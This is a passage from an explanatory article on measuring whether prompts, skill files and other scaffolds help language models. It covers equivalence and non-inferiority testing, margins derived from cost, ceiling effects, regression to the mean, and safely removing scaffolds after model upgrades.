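Here d is the share of tasks whose outcome changes between the two arms. Singh presents this as the number needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. That is correct for a single one-sided test, but the chance of passing both one-sided tests is only about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises that chance to 80%, and the table uses 1.282.

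| Margin | Tasks needed if 3% of outcomes change | Tasks needed if 30% of outcomes change |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 100 | 1,030 |
| ±2 points | 640 | 6,400 |
| ±1 point | 2,600 | 25,700 |

A five-point equivalence test needs a tenth as many tasks at a baseline of 96% as at 50%, because fewer outcomes can change. But a scaffold that adds one unit of log-odds would usually pass the test at 96%, even though it would clearly fail at 50%.

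A team can check that its test can detect a benefit by including a change that ought to work, such as a one-sentence hint with the missing knowledge. If the hint doesn't raise the score either, a null result for the skill file is only weak evidence that the file is useless. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) contains a similar check, which shows that its test could fail a system. With 635 rules and a margin of five points, one cheaper system passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, while the best version of another would have needed a margin of 12.

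### Setting the margin from the cost of a failure

Many studies choose a margin for statistical reasons. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses a margin of three points out of 100, partly because that is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five points to compare eight models at the ceiling, because the next group of models scored 30 to 48 points lower. That margin is sensible for choosing between the groups, but if each failure matters, five points could be larger than the total failure rate.

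Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin for equivalence in advance.

A team can derive its margin from costs instead. If a scaffold costs c per job and each failure costs L, it breaks even when

gain = c / L

Suppose the team runs 10,000 jobs a month, each failure costs $20 to repair, and the skill file costs $500 a month in tokens and upkeep. The file costs $0.05 per job, so it breaks even if it raises the success rate by a quarter of a percentage point. With a five-point margin, the team would treat a saving of up to $10,000 a month as negligible.

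If the team runs only 200 jobs a month, with a failure rate of 4%, the file could save at most eight repairs, worth $160. If the file still costs $500, it can't pay for itself on this work even if it is perfect, so the team can drop it without testing it.

Testing is harder in the larger case. To show that the gain is below a quarter of a point, the team needs a one-sided test with about 30,000 tasks, according to Singh's original formula, if 3% of outcomes change. It needs far fewer if it knows which jobs tend to fail. Suppose nearly all the failures come from analyses of grouped data, which make up 5% of the work. An overall gain of a quarter of a point then means a gain of five points on those analyses. If 30% of their outcomes change between arms, about 740 such tasks are enough. This assumes that the file has no effect on the other 95% of jobs, which the team has to check separately.

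### A coding skill tested near the ceiling

*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a skill, based on the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas, that instructs the model to treat each program as a conjecture and try to refute it with severe tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 163 short Python problems under four conditions: without the skill, with the full skill, with only its headings, and with a placebo of the same length that gave ordinary programming advice.

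| Condition | Solved | Score | 95% interval for the gain over no skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 155 | 95.1% | – |
| Full skill | 156 | 95.7% | −1.8 to +3.1 points |
| Headings only | 156 | 95.7% | −1.2 to +3.1 points |
| Placebo | 158 | 96.9% | −0.6 to +4.9 points |

Before collecting the data, İşcan registered the hypothesis that the full skill would add at least five points. There were only eight failures to fix, so even a perfect score would have added 4.9 points, and the results could not have confirmed the hypothesis.

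All the differences fell within the five-point margin that İşcan had also set in advance, so the four conditions were formally equivalent. But İşcan calls the result a "ceiling-limited non-detection" and does not treat it as proof that the skill has no effect. The placebo's interval supports this caution because, although it lies within the margin, its upper end corresponds to solving all eight of the failed problems.

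To leave more room for improvement, İşcan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model wrote eight programs for each of 164 problems, and a problem counted as solved if any of the eight passed. The score was 34.8% without the skill, 56.7% with the full skill, 56.7% with only the headings and 54.3% with the placebo. The skill clearly helped, but so did the headings and the placebo, which didn't include its procedure.

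This result is better evidence against the Popperian content than the near-ceiling result was, but it isn't conclusive. The interval for the full skill against the placebo runs from −4.3 to +9.2 points, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. The full skill and the headings-only version also specified an output format, and the plain condition didn't, so part of the 22-point gain may come from answers that were easier for the grader to read. A small model may also be unable to carry out a procedure that would help a stronger one on harder programs.

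A pilot with seven problems showed a gain of 14 points for Sonnet, or one problem out of seven. The gain nearly disappeared in the full test.

### Tasks the model would have solved anyway

A team can just as easily conclude wrongly that a scaffold is useful. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the model solves each of them 90% of the time without the scaffold. It will fail about 50 in one run. To give the scaffold room to help, the team reruns only those 50 with the scaffold. Even if the scaffold has no effect, the model will solve about 45 of them, so the scaffold will seem to have raised the score on these tasks from 0% to 90%.

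The 50 tasks were no harder than the others. The model was unlucky on them the first time and had its usual success rate the second time. This is regression to the mean: results chosen for being extreme tend to be closer to average when repeated. If the team had also rerun the other 450 tasks, the model would have failed about 45 of them, and the total score would have stayed about the same.

The same thing can happen with the four failures in the running example. If they came from the ten tasks that the model solves 60% of the time, the model would solve two or three of the four on a second attempt, even with a worthless skill file.

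Requiring two failures doesn't solve the problem, because the model would fail about five of the 500 tasks twice in a row and still have a 90% chance of solving each of them on the next attempt.

The team can fix this by using one set of runs to choose the tasks, then measuring the gain on new runs with and without the scaffold. In the example, the model would then solve about 45 of the 50 tasks either way. The team can keep the original failures as a record of how it chose the tasks, but must leave them out of the baseline. If the scaffold helps in the new comparison, the result applies to tasks like the selected ones, and the gain on the whole test will usually be smaller.

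### Tuning on the test and trying many versions

Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but they don't help if the team has fitted the scaffold to the tasks. Suppose the team reads the logs of the four failures, adds an instruction to the file for each, and then scores 100 out of 100. The new instructions might be good general advice or might work only for those four tasks. Rerunning the same test can't show which, so the team needs tasks that nobody used while writing the file.

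Trying several versions adds a further bias. Suppose the team writes ten versions of the file, all worthless, and runs each once on the 100 tasks. If the model always solves 90 of the tasks and solves each of the other ten 60% of the time, each version will score 96 on average, but the best of the ten will score about 98.3 on average. The team would see an apparent gain of more than two points and could easily make up a reason why that version worked.

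Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a team choosing a replacement for an existing model. They allowed a loss of up to 2 points and created 100 candidates that each lost 2.05. When they tested every candidate at the 5% level and released any that passed, at least one harmful candidate got through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

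A team with a skill file can avoid that correction by splitting its tasks into a development set and a test set. It can write, edit and compare as many versions as it likes on the development set, then freeze one version and test it once against the baseline on the test set. If that version fails and the team edits the file again, the team needs new test tasks, because the old ones have influenced the file.

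### Choosing a threshold after seeing the results

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The scaffolds were work procedures and training for people using an AI assistant, Microsoft Copilot, but the measurement problem is the same. In the relevant task, each person wrote a response to concerns about AI. Half had training that encouraged them to treat the assistant as a thought partner, and half had standard training. A language model graded the documents out of 20.

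The grader gave 68.1% of the documents the full 20 marks. The average was 18.1 with the partnership training and 17.3 with the standard training, a difference that was not significant in the planned comparison (p = 0.223). After seeing how many documents had full marks, Farach and colleagues compared the share with full marks in each group. It was 77.0% with the partnership training and 61.8% with the standard training, a significant difference (p = 0.022).

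| Score counted as a success | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.07 | 0.022 |
| 19 or more | 2.00 | 0.029 |
| 18 or more | 1.87 | 0.049 |
| 17 or more | 1.61 | 0.131 |

Counting full marks is a reasonable way to analyze scores that pile up at the maximum, but the researchers chose it after the planned analysis had failed, when they could also have chosen other methods. They say so and call the finding exploratory. It is a good hypothesis to test in a new experiment with the threshold set in advance.

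Missing documents are a more serious weakness. Of the 194 people assigned to each group, 87 produced a document after the partnership training and 123 after the standard training. If people without a document are counted as falling short of full marks, the shares with full marks become 35% and 39%, and the advantage reverses. That may be unfair to the partnership training, since its group worked in the afternoon and had just finished a more demanding exercise. Farach and colleagues calculated that, depending on who dropped out, the true effect could be anywhere from −10 to +31 percentage points.

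Lenient grading probably caused much of the ceiling. On a sample graded by both people and the model, people gave this task an average score of 11.8 and the model gave it 17.3. A stricter grader might have revealed a difference, although the human graders often disagreed with each other.

Earlier the same day, pairs of employees had written a plan together, a task with no comparable ceiling effect. Pairs who had to follow a structured procedure with the assistant averaged 10.7 out of 22, while pairs who worked as they liked averaged 15.6. Time of day and missing documents affect this comparison too, but the pairs following the procedure still scored lower under the researchers' worst-case assumptions about who dropped out.

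### Removing a scaffold after a model upgrade

A better model may no longer need a scaffold that helped its predecessor. Removing the scaffold is a separate decision from upgrading the model, and the team has to compare the new model with and without it. Suppose the old model scores 90% with a skill file, and the new one scores 95% without the file and 98% with it. Removing the file would raise the new model's failure rate from 2% to 5%, but the team would miss this if it compared only the old model's 90% with the new model's 95%.

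To justify removing the scaffold, the team can use a non-inferiority test, which is one half of the equivalence test. It tests whether removal lowers the score by less than a margin, m, set beforehand. If the lower confidence limit for the change in score is above −m, the team can remove the scaffold.

A rule that permits removing the scaffold whenever a test finds no significant harm is much weaker than a non-inferiority test. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a change truly lowers the score by 20 points, the margin is 5, and the standard error is 10. The change would pass the "no detected harm" rule 56% of the time and a non-inferiority test less than 0.1% of the time. Noisier data make the rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority test harder to pass.

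In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a cheaper controller takes over some of an agent's steps. With the model Kimi, the controller caused no statistically significant drop in success, but the confidence interval extended to a loss of five points, so the paper does not count the result as evidence of non-inferiority.

If the team with the skill file had 97 successes with it and 96 without, the one-sided lower confidence limit on the effect of removing the file would be −3.8 points, so failures could rise from three per hundred jobs to almost seven. The team would need about 1,850 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is under one point, assuming that removal makes no difference to the overall success rate and that 3% of individual outcomes change.

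An average can also hide a loss on one kind of task. Zhang and colleagues simulated a change that improved performance on 31 kinds of task but lowered it on another by slightly more than the tolerance. With 512 examples of each kind, the change passed the "no detected harm" rule in 99.7% of trials. Requiring it to pass a separate non-inferiority test on every kind of task reduced this to 2.6%.

One procedure keeps the existing version whenever the evidence for a change is too weak. This prevents harmful changes, but it can also keep a useless scaffold indefinitely. In tests on real data with only 35 to 37 examples per category, the procedure rejected every proposed change. Keeping the scaffold is a sensible default when it is cheap to run and failures are expensive. If the scaffold costs more than the failures it might prevent, the team should require evidence that it still helps.

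Developers' own accounts of removing scaffolds are less formal. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, its standing instructions, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It reports "no measurable loss" on the company's coding evaluations but gives no margin or interval. Some of the old rules were meant to prevent rare disasters such as deleted files, which ordinary coding tests could easily miss. Anthropic also moved some instructions into skills that the model loads when needed, so the change was partly a reorganization.

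An Anthropic post on a harness for building whole applications describes how one of the company's engineers first cut the harness back radically. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one component at a time. With Opus 4.6, the component that divided the work into short stages was no longer necessary. Without the planner, the model built applications with fewer features, so the engineer kept the planner. A separate evaluator, which tested the finished application, was worth its cost only on work beyond what the model could do reliably alone. These judgments came from logs and finished applications rather than a repeated controlled comparison, but they show why a team should test on tasks near the model's limit before it removes a component.

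Removing components one at a time also has risks. If two components prevent the same failure, the team can remove either one without loss, but removing both does harm. Zhang and colleagues also point out that small permitted losses add up. Five removals that each lower the score by just under one point could take it from 97% to about 92%. The team should therefore compare the final version with the original as well as with the previous step.

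OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting with a fresh baseline and the smallest prompt that preserves what the product has to do, then adjusting the prompt on representative examples. This avoids keeping old instructions out of habit, but it makes it easy to lose a safeguard that is rarely needed. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default, so developers should reconsider old instructions such as "be concise". A new model may also need instructions that its predecessor didn't. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes proposes a next step and waits for confirmation, so the guide suggests adding an instruction to continue.

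### From the result to a conclusion

The table applies only if the team has already checked the tasks and graders for faults. "Break-even" is the gain at which the scaffold's benefit equals its cost. A scaffold that doesn't change the score can still be worth keeping if it reduces cost or makes results more consistent.

| Observed result | Permitted conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline is near the ceiling, and the interval includes both no gain and the removal of most failures | Untested | Compare on harder tasks that need the scaffold |
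| The baseline is near the ceiling, and the scaffold passes an equivalence test with a margin of a few points | Little effect on the average score for these tasks; untested on harder ones | Compare the margin with the break-even gain and the headroom |
| Removing every failure would save less than the scaffold costs | Not worth its cost on this work | Drop it for this work |
| The tasks leave room, a hint raises the score, and the whole interval is below break-even | Not worth its cost for this model and kind of task | Drop it, and test again if the model or the work changes |
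| The tasks leave room, but the interval includes gains above and below break-even | Undecided | Add tasks, or repeat runs if outcomes vary by chance |
| The whole interval is above break-even on new tasks with fresh runs in both arms | Useful for this model, harness and kind of task | Adopt it; add a placebo arm to learn whether the content matters |
| The gain appears only on tasks chosen because the baseline run failed them | No evidence of benefit | Run both arms again on those tasks |
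| The gain appears only in the best of many versions, or at a threshold chosen afterwards | A hypothesis | Fix the version and threshold, then test on new tasks |
| The whole interval is below zero | Harmful on these tasks | Read the logs of the broken tasks and revise or remove the scaffold |
| Removing the scaffold causes no significant loss, but the lower limit is beyond the margin | Removal not shown to be safe | Keep the scaffold if it is cheap, or collect more data |
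| After removal, the lower limit is within the margin for every important kind of task | Safe to remove for the measured outcomes | Remove it, watch for rare faults, and keep the original for later comparisons |
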